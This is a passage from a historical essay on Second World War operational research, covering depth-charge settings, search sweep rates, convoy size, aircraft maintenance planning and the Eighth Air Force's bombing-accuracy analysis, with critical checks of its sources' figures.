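These rules reflected Morse and Kimball's view that analysts should stay out of command altogether. They had found that a trained analyst who moved into an executive post lost much of his value as an analyst, because having to make decisions made it harder to look at an operation impersonally. The career of the geophysicist Ellis Johnson complicates this advice. Johnson led a separate Navy group that studied mines. According to Story, the group had little influence on large decisions after it moved into the Navy's central staff. Johnson put on a uniform in August 1942, by his own account because the Navy found him too much of a nuisance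 as a civilian. By 1945 he was directing minelaying for General Curtis LeMay's bombers in the Pacific.

There Johnson could press for his own ideas. He proposed that aircraft lay mines singly, at night and below 5,000 feet, and Story reports that bomber losses fell to about a tenth of their earlier level once most raids used these tactics. Between March and August 1945 the bombers laid 12,053 mines, which sank about 606 merchant ships, with the loss of 15 aircraft. Giving up his independence to get the campaign carried out was probably the right choice for Johnson because he had already finished his analysis, but it would probably have been the wrong one for an analyst who still had to find out whether the idea worked.

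### A lawyer's section at the Eighth Air Force

The US Eighth Air Force, which flew daylight bombing raids from England against Germany and occupied Europe, modeled its Operational Analysis Section on the British pattern. The section served one headquarters rather than belonging to a central pool of scientists. Its first head was John M. Harlan, a New York lawyer who later became a Supreme Court justice. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Operations Analysis in the Eighth Air Force* lists mathematicians, physicists, engineers, economists, architects, business analysts, a newsman and other lawyers among the section's members.

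Harlan lacked the graduate training in scientific research that Morse and Kimball asked for. But he was a trial lawyer, and trial lawyers know how to question witnesses, test evidence and present a technical case to laypeople. Those skills may have been what the section most needed in its head, since the mathematicians on the staff could do the calculations.

The section's first job was to find out how accurate the bombing was. When the analysts arrived in late October 1942, the Eighth had no system for collecting data on visual bombing, in which the bombardier aims at a target he can see. The analysts used cameras that took photographs automatically during the bomb run. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they concluded from these pictures that all the bombers in a group should release when their leader did, instead of each bombardier choosing his own moment. This went against existing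 procedure and what most airmen believed.

Measured bombing accuracy then rose. *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis* reports that less than 15 per cent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point in October 1942, and more than 60 per cent in October 1944. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 41.5 per cent for visually aimed bombs by October 1944. The two sources must have counted different missions or left out different bombs.

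The October 1942 figure is also doubtful. The Eighth had no regular way of measuring accuracy that month, so the figure probably rests on a few missions. For 1943, Air Force Magazine (2008) gives an average error of 1,200 feet and puts 16 per cent of bombs inside the 1,000-foot circle. These numbers do not fit together well, because an average error of 1,200 feet would have put roughly 40 per cent of bombs inside the circle if they had scattered around the aiming point in the usual bell-shaped way. The average may have excluded bombs that missed by miles. Still, judging by the 16 per cent figure, most of the gain seems to have come after the section's first year.

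Bombing through cloud improved much less, and the weather over Germany was usually bad. With only radar or radio aids, about 5 per cent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. In October 1944, 41.5 per cent of the Eighth's visually aimed bombs fell within that distance. If the Eighth had dropped half its bombs that month using only radar or radio aids, the overall share would have been about 23 per cent.

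Several other things could have raised visual accuracy. The first American heavy bomber group in the campaign was poorly trained, and its bombardiers had had little practice. *AWPD 42 Tab C*, part of a 1942 American plan for the air war, predicted that accuracy would improve for that reason. Commanders were also learning, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, describes them as ready to use their earliest missions to test techniques and equipment. By late 1944 long-range fighters were also protecting the bombers, which made it easier to hold a steady course over the target. Comparing one October with another removes some of the effect of season, but it doesn't remove the effects of these other changes.

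The analysts' strongest claim to credit is for the measurements, because nobody could have told which changes helped without measuring the results. They also have a good claim to credit for the change in bomb release, because they argued for it against common opinion. Their share of the total improvement is unknown, and nobody at the time had reason to keep some groups on the old method for comparison.

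### The Navy group after 1945

Most wartime research groups closed when the war ended. In August 1945, Admiral King asked the Secretary of the Navy to keep the Navy's operations research group at about a quarter of its size, and the Secretary agreed within two days. It became the Operations Evaluation Group, with about 25 scientists. MIT took over the contract in November. Story assumes this was largely because Morse had returned to MIT and argued for it.

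Under the new contract, the group worked for the office of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer. The Office of Naval Research paid for the group because the Chief's office had no research money of its own. This usefully separated the people who paid the analysts from the people whose operations they studied.

Steinhardt, the analyst from Recife, ran the group for 16 years and worried constantly that his staff would become too friendly with the officers they advised. He told them that if everyone at a command thought they were great, they were not doing a good job. Phil DePoy, who joined in 1959 and later led CNA, warned everyone to say nothing nice about him when Steinhardt visited. Steinhardt also removed at least 6 per cent of his staff each year. He seems to have thought that acceptance had become a greater danger than the rejection Morse had worried about.

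The field programme nearly disappeared in peacetime. By 1950 it consisted mainly of a few analysts who supported weapons testing, while about half the scientific staff worked beside officers in the Chief of Naval Operations' divisions. When the Korean War began that June, the group cancelled leave and sent analysts to Pearl Harbor, Japan, combat ships and a Marine air wing in Korea. One of them is the only CNA analyst to have died in combat.

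In 1962 the group became part of the new Center for Naval Analyses, which had three outside sponsors before it became independent in 1990. The Center sent 22 field analysts to the Gulf for the war of 1990–91, and when they returned, they compiled an 18-volume account of the war's lessons for the Navy and Marine Corps. About 85 more went to combat zones in the first years of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. In 2017 Boroughs reported that dozens of analysts were still serving with commands at sea and ashore each year.

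## Turning operational records into a recommendation

By August 1941 Coastal Command's aircraft had been attacking German submarines, or U-boats, for two years with little success. E. J. Williams, of the command's operational research section, analysed the results in a report that the Air Ministry's history ranks among the classics of operational research. About 1 per cent of attacks had definitely sunk the U-boat, another 2.5 per cent had probably sunk it, and a further 15 per cent had done some damage.

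The section had 16 members on average and 25 at most, according to Lancaster University's account of its work. Coastal Command protected convoys, hunted U-boats and attacked enemy ships. The section studied all three, but attacks on U-boats had the most room for improvement. Several hundred hours of flying might lead to a single sighting, and the crew then had a few minutes to act on it.

### The depth-charge setting

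A depth charge is an explosive set in advance to go off at a chosen depth underwater. An aircraft dropped several in a line, called a "stick". The crew could not change the setting during an attack, so one depth had to suit every U-boat they might meet. They usually used 100 to 150 feet. According to Lancaster University, planners based this on how deep a U-boat could dive between the moment its crew saw the aircraft and the moment the charge exploded.

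That calculation suited a U-boat that had seen the aircraft in good time. But an aircrew had little chance of hitting such a boat, because they knew less about its position with every second it spent underwater. Williams found that in about 40 per cent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. He estimated that a U-boat in this group was potentially about ten times as good a target as one that had been out of sight for longer.

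Out of 100 attacks, 60 would be on long-submerged U-boats and 40 on boats at or near the surface. If each attack in the first group counts as 1 and each in the second as 10, the groups are worth 60 and 400, so about 87 per cent of the potential sinkings are among the boats at or near the surface. The factor of ten was only an estimate, but the conclusion would hold even with a factor of three, which would still give those boats two-thirds of the potential sinkings.

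At the deep setting, charges exploded too far below these boats to sink them. A 250-pound depth charge would probably sink a U-boat only within 15 to 20 feet, so one that exploded at 100 feet could sink nothing shallower than about 80 feet. An explosion at 25 feet could sink a boat anywhere from about 5 to 45 feet down.

A more powerful explosive would also have helped, and the section pressed for one. The volume of water in which a charge is lethal grows with the cube of the lethal radius, so a 20 per cent larger radius gives a 73 per cent larger volume. But the radius was hard to increase because, according to Lancaster University, the section found that the power of an explosion fell more nearly with the square of the distance, while the Admiralty believed it fell in proportion to distance. By the section's finding, an explosive 50 per cent more powerful would have a lethal radius only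 about 22 per cent larger, rather than the 50 per cent implied by the Admiralty's view.

A paper of December 1939 had pointed out the importance of surfaced U-boats before Williams did, and Coastal Command's air staff knew it too, yet the charges were still exploding too deep. Williams added an estimate of how much this reduced the attacks' effectiveness. By the end of 1941 the command had moved to a setting of 50 feet, which Morse and Kimball describe as a compromise between "deep setters" and "shallow setters". The section still thought this was too deep, especially as fuse errors could make the charges explode at 65 feet. A firing mechanism that worked at 25 feet arrived only in July 1942. The command also told pilots not to attack a U-boat that had been underwater for more than half a minute.

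Morse and Kimball report a calculation that changing the depth-charge setting from 50 to 25 feet would at least triple an average attack's chance of success. They write that, in practice, effectiveness more than doubled within a few months. This roughly fits Lancaster University's figure for the second half of 1942, when 7 per cent of attacks sank a U-boat. HistoryNet claims an instant fivefold gain from an American change from 75 to 25 feet.

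None of these figures isolates the effect of the depth setting. In April 1942, three months before the new firing mechanism, Coastal Command began to receive depth charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive. The historian Colin F. Baxter credits the Torpex charge with finally giving Allied aircraft a war-winning weapon against submarines. But even a Torpex charge exploding 100 feet down would have done little to a surfaced U-boat, so the new setting probably accounted for part of the Torpex charge's success.

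### Sweep rates

Crews also had to find the U-boats. In April 1941, according to HistoryNet, Blackett compared the hours aircraft spent on patrol with the time U-boats spent on the surface. He calculated on the back of an envelope that crews should have been seeing four times as many U-boats as they were. Morse and Kimball turned this kind of comparison into a general method based on the sweep rate, the area one aircraft or ship searches in an hour or a day.

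They worked it out in two ways. The operational sweep rate, *Q*, is the area that an aircraft effectively searched, judging by what it found:

*Q* = (*C* × *A*) / (*N* × *T*)

Here *C* is the number of contacts with enemy craft, *A* is the area of sea in square miles, *N* is the average number of enemy craft in that area, and *T* is the total hours aircraft spent searching it. *Q* is therefore the number of contacts per hour divided by the number of enemy craft per square mile.

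The theoretical sweep rate, *Q*₀, is the area that the aircraft should have been able to search:

*Q*₀ = 2 × *R* × *v*

*R* is the distance at which the crew can detect a target on either side, and *v* is the aircraft's speed. The aircraft searches a strip 2*R* wide and covers *v* miles of it every hour.

Coastal Command searched about 130,000 square miles of the Bay of Biscay, which most U-boats crossed on their way to and from the Atlantic. Suppose 13 U-boats were there on average and crews made 30 sightings in 1,000 hours. Then *Q* = (30 × 130,000) / (13 × 1,000) = 300 square miles an hour. A patrol aircraft flew at about 150 knots, and its crew could see a surfaced U-boat from about 10 miles away, so *Q*₀ = 2 × 10 × 150 = 3,000. The numbers of U-boats and sightings are invented, but Morse and Kimball give a rate of about 300 for the Bay in the first half of 1942 and again in the first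 half of 1943.

A tenfold gap was worth investigating under Morse and Kimball's rule, which was to attend only to differences of about a factor of three or more. They called this factor a "hemibel", or half a bel, because a bel is a factor of ten and the square root of 10 is about 3.2. One reason for the rule was that analysts often knew *N* only to within a factor of three, so a smaller difference in sweep rate might just reflect error in *N*. The other was their experience that an operation going badly often had a single bottleneck, and that removing it could improve results several times over. If the actual rate was already within a factor of three of the theoretical one, they thought that improving the details was most unlikely to make much difference.

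American submarines hunting merchant ships passed this test. A submarine covered about 200 miles a day and could see a ship 15 to 20 miles away on either side, so its theoretical search rate was 6,000 to 8,000 square miles a day. In two patrol areas the operational rate was close to that, and Morse and Kimball concluded that the lookouts were missing little. In the Bay of Biscay, they attributed a factor of about five in the shortfall to U-boats staying underwater by day, when most of the aircraft flew. The remaining factor of two may have come from tired lookouts and similar causes.

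Sweep rates also exposed bad planning. In one coastal region, the rate for antisubmarine aircraft was consistently about a third of that in two neighbouring regions. The U-boats there were no warier, and even experienced squadrons did badly. Analysts then sorted the flying by distance from shore. Three-quarters of it was in the zone nearest the coast, where an hour's flying produced only a tenth as many contacts as in the outermost zone. Less than 1 per cent of the flying was in the outermost zone. The planners had missed this because most of the flying was close to shore, so most of the contacts were too. Going by the totals, they might well have sent even more aircraft there.

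Morse and Kimball estimated that moving 2,000 flying hours a month to the outermost zone would roughly double the region's contacts if the U-boats did not react. But after commanders spread the flying more evenly, the U-boats became cautious, and the outer zone's yield fell to four or five contacts per thousand hours, still about three times the inshore yield. Those ratios imply about 1.5 contacts per thousand hours inshore and, at first, about 15 in the outer zone. Moving 2,000 hours would therefore have gained about 27 contacts a month at the original rate, but only about six at the later rate. Commanders moved only some of the flying because patrols near the coast also served purposes other than finding U-boats.

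Early in 1944 Coastal Command's operational research section wanted to know whether radar operators missed more targets late in a watch. If operators stayed equally alert throughout, the share of contacts made after 70 minutes, for example, should have matched the share of watches that lasted that long, but it didn't. Performance peaked after about a quarter of an hour and was low by 40 minutes. The section and a group of psychologists at Cambridge both recommended watches of no more than half an hour. The command, where the average watch had lasted well over an hour, settled on 45 minutes.

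A sudden fall in the sweep rate could also be a sign of a new enemy tactic. In late summer 1942 the rate in the Bay dropped to about a fifth of its earlier value because U-boats had begun carrying receivers that detected the aircraft's radar. In early 1943 the command began fitting radar with a shorter wavelength, which those receivers could not detect. By midsummer the rate had returned to its level of a year earlier.

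### Guns on merchant ships

Before analysts could calculate a sweep rate, they had to decide that contacts were what mattered. An accurate measure of effectiveness can still lead to the wrong decision if it doesn't reflect the operation's purpose, as nearly happened with the anti-aircraft guns on British merchant ships.

Early in the war, aircraft were seriously damaging merchant ships in the Mediterranean, so the British began putting guns on them. The programme was expensive, and the guns were needed elsewhere. The crews had little training, and experience soon suggested that they would hardly ever hit an attacker. People argued for nearly a year about whether the guns were worthwhile. Analysts then examined the records and found that the guns had shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4 per cent of attacks.

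Although the guns failed by that measure, the British had installed them to protect the ships, so the analysts next compared the fate of ships that fired with that of ships that did not. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* reports that an aircraft bombing in level flight sank its target in 25 per cent of attacks when the ship held its fire and in 10 per cent when it fired. In 100 attacks, the guns would therefore bring down about four aircraft and save about 15 ships. Gunfire evidently spoiled the bombers' aim even when it missed. The results for dive-bombing were similar, and the ships kept their guns.

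The comparison is imperfect because the ships that fired were not chosen at random. Some ships that did not fire may have had no gun, and others may have been taken by surprise, which probably made them easier to hit. Some of the 15-point difference may therefore reflect surprise or poor crews. The guns would probably still look worthwhile if the true benefit were only half as large, since each ship saved was worth far more than a gun.

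Analysts sometimes had to weigh the cost of a defence as well as the number of ships it saved. The Allies also fitted merchant ships with nets, hung from booms, to catch torpedoes. The nets stopped 85 per cent of one type of German torpedo and 20 per cent of another. About 60 per cent of the torpedoes U-boats carried were of the first type and 40 per cent of the second, so a net stopped 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 20 = 59 per cent of the torpedoes that hit it. Because the net covered three-quarters of the ship, the overall protection was about 44 per cent.

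The nets seem to have worked about that well. U-boats torpedoed ten ships that had their nets in use. Seven or eight would probably have sunk without the nets, and analysts credited the nets with saving the equivalent of three or four ships. But by then the Allies had fitted nets to 590 ships, at about twice the cost of the ships and cargoes saved. The analysts recommended fitting no more.

### Gordon's flying plan

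Cecil Gordon, the biologist whose planning system the RAF was slow to adopt outside Coastal Command, had to change squadrons' daily routines. Changing a fuse setting had not required this. The command was short of suitable aircraft and asked the section how to reduce maintenance so that the aircraft it had could fly more. Williams began the work in 1942 and Gordon supervised it.

Gordon's group recorded how many hours each aircraft spent in the air and under maintenance, and how many days it spent waiting for parts or standing ready without flying. A report in November 1942 concluded that maintenance work grows in proportion to the hours flown, so a squadron that flies 1,752 hours a month needs about twice as much maintenance as one that flies 876. But the RAF was assigning ground crew by the number of aircraft in a squadron.

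The report also questioned whether a squadron should keep as many aircraft as possible ready to fly. A squadron that always has many aircraft ready may not be flying enough. Suppose a squadron's mechanics can do 12,000 hours of work a month and each hour of flying creates 10 hours of work. They can then support 1,200 hours of flying. If the squadron flies only 800, the mechanics will easily keep up and plenty of aircraft will be ready, but a third of the mechanics' capacity will go unused.

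The section tested this on No. 502 Squadron, which flew Whitley bombers on antisubmarine patrols. Under its plan, aircraft flew whenever the weather allowed. The section then added one flight per suitable day until at least one aircraft was always waiting for a mechanic, a sign that the ground crew as a whole was fully occupied. One observer recorded the state of each aircraft every half-hour. The section also tracked the men's time to check whether one trade, such as the electricians, was holding up the rest.

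In three of the trial's five months, the squadron flew 61 per cent more per aircraft than its own previous best. It also beat the best average any squadron had achieved over a single period by 79 per cent. The Air Ministry's history credits most of the increase to the flying plan, since the section had changed little else. The 61 per cent figure is safer than HistoryNet's claim that the method doubled each aircraft's monthly flying hours. Even so, it may be somewhat high for an ordinary squadron, because men may work harder when they know someone is recording their work every half-hour.

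A plan like this needed more cooperation than changing a fuse did. A base commander greeted T. E. Easterfield, another member of the section who worked on the study, by asking what on earth yet another scientist could find to do. Gordon had an abrasive manner, and one older officer called him a "marvelously efficient chap" but "no gentleman". The trial gave the command a result from one of its own squadrons, which was probably more persuasive than the theory. The section then had to help design the staff procedures for setting each squadron's flying task and ground crew numbers, because nobody else knew how the system worked.

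### Simple arithmetic and records worth trusting

The mathematics in all four cases was mostly multiplication and division. Before the Normandy landings, the section did need a fairly intricate formula to relate the time a U-boat could spend on the surface to the varying gaps between patrolling aircraft. But the Air Ministry's history describes this as one of the few studies that needed such mathematics. Officers could follow a simple calculation and argue with its assumptions, although they still had to trust the numbers that went into it.

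Checking those numbers at their source was often more work than doing the calculation. At the end of 1942, aircraft were still sinking fewer U-boats than the section had hoped. The air staff wanted a bigger bomb, and the section wanted more small ones. Crews claimed they usually missed by only about 20 yards along the aircraft's path and 10 yards to the side, and the air staff thought this reasonable. The section measured photographs taken during attacks and found errors of 50 to 60 yards along the path and about half that to the side.

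The photographs also showed that the middle of the average stick fell about 60 yards ahead of the U-boat's conning tower. Instructors had told crews to aim ahead to allow for the submarine's movement, but crews were aiming too far ahead. They could correct this without new equipment.

The section then recommended increasing the distance between charges from 36 to 100 feet. A stick of six charges 36 feet apart is 180 feet long, so if its centre misses the target by 150 feet along the line of the stick, the nearest charge is still 60 feet away. At 100-foot spacing the stick is 500 feet long and would straddle the target, although with wider gaps between charges. The section calculated that the change would raise the share of attacks that sank a U-boat from 19 to 26 per cent, and Coastal Command adopted it in March 1943. The gain was little more than a third, far less than a hemibel, but the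 change was well worth making because it took almost no resources. Morse and Kimball's rule is therefore more useful for deciding where to look first than for deciding which improvements to make.

The analysts also preferred operational records to laboratory theory. The Telecommunications Research Establishment, the radar laboratory, had calculated that radar range grew with the square root of an aircraft's height. Its trials seemed to confirm this, so the air staff favoured flying high. But echoes from the waves also spread as the aircraft climbed, and hid nearby targets. Operational results showed little or no benefit from searching above 2,000 feet with the radar then in use. The section, the laboratory and the command's signals branch argued about this until autumn 1942, when German radar receivers changed the problem.

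How quickly a change happened depended most on whether the commander had the authority to make it. Coastal Command could shorten radar watches or space out its depth charges by issuing an instruction. It could not get Torpex that way, because the Admiralty allocated explosives for the war at sea and gave priority to its own torpedoes and antisubmarine mortars. The 25-foot setting also had to wait for a new mechanism. Some recommendations from the section's review of navigation at the end of 1942 took many months to carry out, mainly because the equipment was hard to produce and others wanted it too.

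### How much did the analysts contribute?

HistoryNet acknowledges the role of new weapons, better radar and codebreaking in defeating the U-boats, but argues that operational research "pulled it all together". John Slessor, who took over Coastal Command in February 1943, wrote in 1946 that much of the credit for the 1943 victory belonged to Blackett, Williams and their colleagues, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. But in his later autobiography he scorned "slide-rule strategy".

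It helps to split up the result. The number of U-boats that aircraft sank in an area is roughly:

hours flown × sweep rate × U-boats per square mile × share of contacts that ended in a sinking

Gordon's plan raised the first number, camouflage and better lookouts raised the second, and Williams's work on depth charges raised the last. The gains multiply, so several moderate improvements could produce a large one. But new weapons, radar and intelligence raised the same numbers, so it is hard to say how much of the total gain came from the analysts' work.

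The deadliness of attacks is the easiest part to check. According to the Air Ministry's history, 2 or 3 per cent of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal in 1941 and about 40 per cent in 1944, roughly a 16-fold rise. The 1941 figure looks very much like Williams's result for all attacks, including those on submerged boats, so the true rise for visible boats was probably smaller. If the change in depth setting made attacks two to three times as deadly and the wider spacing added another 37 per cent, together they explain a factor of about three or four. Torpex, better aim and other causes would account for the remaining factor of four to six. The section deserves some credit for the better aim too, because its photographs revealed the errors.

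It is harder to credit the analysts with the gains in searching. In the spring of 1941, before Blackett's section existed, one of Coastal Command's own groups asked to paint its aircraft a pale colour. The section encouraged experiments with pale paint, and a standard white scheme followed by the end of the year. HistoryNet nevertheless credits the section with finding that black undersides gave patrol aircraft away, and says that sightings soared after the RAF painted them white. The large swings in the Bay's sweep rate came mainly from radar and the German receivers. Engineers built the radar sets, and the analysts measured the swings and helped the command respond.

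Gordon's trial is good evidence that one squadron could fly more under his system, but it is less clear how much the system added to the whole command's flying, because the command was also getting better aircraft. According to Weapons and Warfare, Slessor noted that planned flying and maintenance arrived at the same time as a programme to convert four-engined aircraft for very long range.

Even by the section's own estimates, those aircraft greatly reduced shipping losses. In the U-boats' second offensive against Atlantic convoys, from August 1942 to May 1943, convoys under attack lost 75 ships in 43 days without air cover and 24 ships in 38 days with it. At the rate without air cover, they would have lost about 66 ships in those 38 days, so air cover apparently saved about 42.

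The effect of codebreaking is harder to separate from that of the analysts' work, because it helped the analysts as well as the crews. Intelligence about U-boat movements helped the analysts estimate *N*, and they sometimes advised on how to use that intelligence. According to HistoryNet, American analysts persuaded the US Navy in 1943 to attack the submarines that refuelled other U-boats at sea, even though this risked revealing that the Allies had broken the German Enigma cipher. The codebreakers supplied the information and the analysts argued for the targets, so both can claim some credit for the results.

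The timing does not suggest that a single recommendation was decisive. Up to the end of 1942, several months after the change to a 25-foot setting, U-boats were still sinking about 45,000 tons of shipping for every boat lost. The figure fell to 28,000 tons in the first four months of 1943, and to 5,000 in the second half of April. The Germans withdrew from the North Atlantic in May. The Air Ministry's history attributes this mainly to growing air power, and less to additional naval escorts. In July, according to an American history hosted by ibiblio, the Allies destroyed 46 U-boats worldwide. It was the first month of the war in which U-boat losses exceeded the number of merchant ships that U-boats sank.

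German decisions also had a large effect on U-boat losses. Between May and the first week of August 1943, when U-boats were crossing the Bay on the surface by day, Allied aircraft sank 28. On 5 August the U-boats went back to staying underwater in daylight. From August to October, 162 crossed the Bay and only three were lost, although the depth charges were no worse than before.

On this evidence, operational research probably made each attack several times deadlier without many more aircraft, though it did not defeat the U-boats on its own. Radar, long-range aircraft and codebreaking gave crews far more chances to attack, but crews would have wasted most of them if their depth charges had still exploded at 100 feet.

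Good attack tactics were of little use when aircraft could not find the U-boats. In 1944 U-boats began to use the schnorkel, a breathing tube that let them run their engines and recharge their batteries while submerged. In June the section estimated that an aircraft searching for schnorkels effectively covered a strip only about 0.3 miles wide. At 150 knots it could search 45 square miles an hour, compared with a theoretical 3,000 when searching for a surfaced U-boat. By then an attack on a visible U-boat was more likely to succeed than ever, but sinkings fell sharply because so few U-boats were visible.

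## Getting a recommendation accepted

Some recommendations were too big for one command to carry out alone and needed the agreement of people outside it, who often had other uses for the same ships and aircraft. In May 1940 Fighter Command's analysts supplied figures for an argument against sending more fighters to France, and most of the fighters stayed in Britain. In the winter of 1942–43 Blackett's group at the Admiralty made a case for larger convoys, and the convoys grew. That same winter, British and American planners asked for far more aircraft over the Bay of Biscay, but the extra aircraft did not come in time.

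### Dowding's graph

After Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, the French pressed Britain for more fighters. Hugh Dowding at Fighter Command wanted to send none. According to HyperWar's *Norway to Dunkirk*, the RAF had 51 fighter squadrons at home and six in France that spring, and Dowding could hardly protect the country and its coastal shipping with fewer than 52.

Operational researchers often tell what happened next as a story about a graph. Shortly before Dowding was due to appear before the War Cabinet, the small group of ministers who directed the war, he asked Harold Larnder's section for help. The scientists compared daily fighter losses with deliveries from the factories and plotted how soon the command would run out of fighters. Dowding showed the graph to Winston Churchill, and the Cabinet sent no more squadrons.

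Suppose, with invented numbers, that a command has 500 fighters, loses 25 a day and receives five. Its strength falls by 20 a day, so the graph is a straight line that reaches zero in 25 days. A minister can read off the date without knowing anything about aircraft. The real figures were worrying too. According to Dowding's official despatch, as reproduced in Flying for Your Life, output at the start of the war was about two Hurricanes and two Spitfires a day.

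The Air Ministry's history supports part of the story. Dowding asked the section for a few rough calculations, which showed how quickly his command would cease to be effective if it kept losing aircraft at the rate it was losing them in France. But the history does not mention a graph, and it says only that Dowding "presumably used" the figures. Larnder's own account, *The Origin of Operational Research* (Larnder, 1984), appeared 44 years after the event. The graph may well have existed, but the scene at the Cabinet table rests on participants' memories, and Larnder would have heard about it secondhand.

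The Cabinet minutes show a more complicated sequence of events. The historian Sebastian Cox compares them with Dowding's despatch in an introduction to *Battle of Britain Despatch* (Dowding and Cox). Cyril Newall, rather than Dowding, did most of the talking at the meeting on 15 May. Newall was Chief of the Air Staff and the government's main adviser on air matters. The next day, with Dowding absent, the Cabinet changed its mind and decided to send the equivalent of four more squadrons, and possibly another two. Newall opposed this and got ministers to accept a shuttle service instead, with Hurricane squadrons flying over from England.

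Dowding evidently didn't think the matter was closed either. On 16 May, according to Weapons and Warfare, he demanded to know how far the Air Staff would let the home defences run down. Aviation Classics' *The letter that changed the course of history* reports that Churchill telegraphed from France to ask for more squadrons and cancelled the order three days later. By these accounts, the decision took most of a week.

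The analysts' figures did not change Dowding's mind, because he had held the same view since before the war. In July 1939 he wrote to the Air Ministry that a plan to send six more squadrons to France, on top of four already promised, would leave Britain's air defence "gravely imperilled". The figures also could not settle the ministers' question, because a loss rate shows how long the fighters will last but not whether France can be saved. Cox points out that if more fighters could have stopped the German breakthrough, sending them would have been the best way to defend Britain too, since it would have kept German aircraft out of French bases. Ministers probably relied on Newall's judgement and the news from the front to decide whether France could be saved.

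### Convoy size at the Admiralty

By the autumn of 1942 U-boats were sinking so many ships that the Admiralty could not wait for more aircraft. Blackett was already analysing how well warships and aircraft protected convoys, and he began to ask whether the convoys were the right size.

The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It thought about 40 ships was best and did not allow more than 60. Its rough rule for escorts was three warships, plus one for every ten merchant ships. According to Weapons and Warfare, which quotes Blackett's account at length, nobody seemed to know where the rule came from.

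The records of the previous two years contradicted the Admiralty's belief. Convoys of fewer than 40 ships had an average size of 32 and lost 2.5 per cent of their ships. Larger convoys had an average size of 54 and lost 1.1 per cent. This is an average loss of about 0.8 ships per small convoy and 0.6 per large one.

According to the Naval Submarine League's review of *Blackett's War*, these statistics came first and another analyst explained them afterwards. Merchant ships fill the area of a convoy, while the escorts guard its edge. If the ships are evenly spaced in a circle of radius *r*, their number is proportional to the area, π*r*², so the length of the edge, 2π*r*, grows only with the square root of the number of ships. A convoy of 60 has three times as many ships as a convoy of 20, but its edge is only 1.73 times as long.

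In practice the difference is even greater, because escorts patrol some distance outside the merchant ships. Suppose the ships fill a circle with a radius of 2 miles and the escorts keep 3 miles outside it. Doubling the number of ships increases the radius of the escorts' circle from 5 miles to about 5.8, so they have a perimeter only 17 per cent longer to guard.

The Admiralty's rule of five escorts for 20 ships and nine for 60 fits this geometry surprisingly well. The larger convoy's edge is 1.73 times as long, so its nine escorts are about as close together as the smaller convoy's five. Blackett noticed that the rule was inconsistent with the belief that small convoys were safer. Three convoys of 20 would need 15 escorts in total, while one convoy of 60 would need nine. The Navy could either put all 15 around the large convoy or use six elsewhere.

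The group expected the Admiralty to resist, so it spent several weeks collecting more evidence, including what captured U-boat crews had to say. It divided a merchant ship's danger into three parts:

- The chance that a U-boat would sight the convoy was nearly the same for large and small convoys.
- The chance that a U-boat would then get past the escorts depended on how many there were per mile of edge.
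- Once inside, a U-boat sank the same number of ships in either case, because even a small convoy had more targets than it could attack.

If escorts are equally spaced, each convoy should lose the same number of ships whatever its size. If 120 ships cross in two convoys of 60 instead of six convoys of 20, the U-boats have a third as many convoys to find and should sink a third as many ships. By this reasoning, a loss rate of 2.5 per cent in convoys of 32 should fall to about 1.5 per cent in convoys of 54. The actual rate was even lower, at 1.1 per cent, perhaps because of stronger escorts or luck.

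One sensible reason to hesitate was that a large convoy is easier to see, mainly because at least one of its ships is likely to be making smoke. An American report on antisubmarine warfare hosted by ibiblio estimates that a submarine could typically sight a single ship from 6 miles away, a convoy of eight from 11 miles and a convoy of 64 from 23 miles. But one convoy of 64 replaces eight convoys of eight, whose sighting distances add up to 88 miles. The sighting distance also levels off at about 24 miles once a convoy has 50 or so ships.

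A better objection was that losses came in clusters. Convoy ONS 5, which left Liverpool with 42 ships in April 1943, lost 13 of them, about as many as the average large convoy in Blackett's figures would have lost in 20 crossings. A few such battles could change an average considerably. The Admiralty had also forbidden convoys of more than 60 ships, so the records contained little or no evidence about them. Anyone who wanted to send 100 ships together had to rely on the reasoning about edges and U-boats.

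The Navy also had little experience of thinking about convoys in this way. *Seamen, Scientists, Historians and Strategy* (Waters, 2023), an address first given in 1978 by a former Naval Staff historian, describes how the Admiralty used to send Lloyd's, the London insurance market, regular figures on ships lost in and out of convoy. It stopped doing so after Britain abandoned the convoy system in the 1870s. Later generations of officers learned that hunting the enemy was "offensive" and that escorting ships was merely defensive. This may explain why an escort rule of unknown origin survived so long.

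The Admiralty issued new orders in the spring of 1943 after what Blackett called "some weeks of earnest argument", and convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing the Atlantic. Blackett is the main source on that argument, so it is hard to tell which point persuaded the Admiralty. He had tested his own confidence by asking himself how he would send his children across the ocean. The change required no new ships or weapons. The new orders came too late to prevent most of the losses that had prompted them, since the Germans withdrew from the North Atlantic in May.

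Sound analysis had not been enough in the First World War. The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* describes a mathematical analysis of convoy defence by Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in peacetime. The Admiralty printed the analysis early in 1918, ignored it and left it in the vaults until a historian found it after the Second World War. Blackett, by contrast, ran a department inside the Admiralty and could keep arguing his case for weeks.

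### The Bay of Biscay and strategy by slide rule

U-boats from the ports of western France had to cross the Bay of Biscay, so aircraft there always had targets, but the boats were hard to find while German receivers could detect the aircraft's radar. By the time Stephen Raushenbush studied the problem, aircraft had made only 22 attacks since October 1942 on the roughly 290 boats that had passed through, according to Weapons and Warfare.

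Raushenbush was an American economist whom the US Navy sent to London that December. With help from E. J. Williams, he worked out that a U-boat could travel about 51 miles underwater before it had to spend some seven hours on the surface recharging its batteries. The patrol zone was 200 miles across, so every boat crossing it would have to surface there. Aircraft with the new 10-centimetre radar, which German receivers could not detect, could surprise the boats even at night.

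He proposed a force of 260 aircraft, 160 of them additional. With 150 U-boats expected every month, the force would attack each one 1.8 times on average and sink 25 a month, or 100 in four months. Williams produced a similar plan for the Admiralty, which called for 190 additional aircraft and projected 22 sinkings a month in an offensive lasting a year.

The forecasts were ambitious. Twenty-two attacks on 290 boats is about 0.08 per boat, so Raushenbush was predicting a 24-fold increase in that rate from a force only 2.6 times as large. Each aircraft would have to make about nine times as many attacks as before. Escaping the German receivers might increase attacks fivefold, judging by how far the sweep rate had fallen when the receivers appeared, but the rest of the increase had to come from better equipment and tactics.

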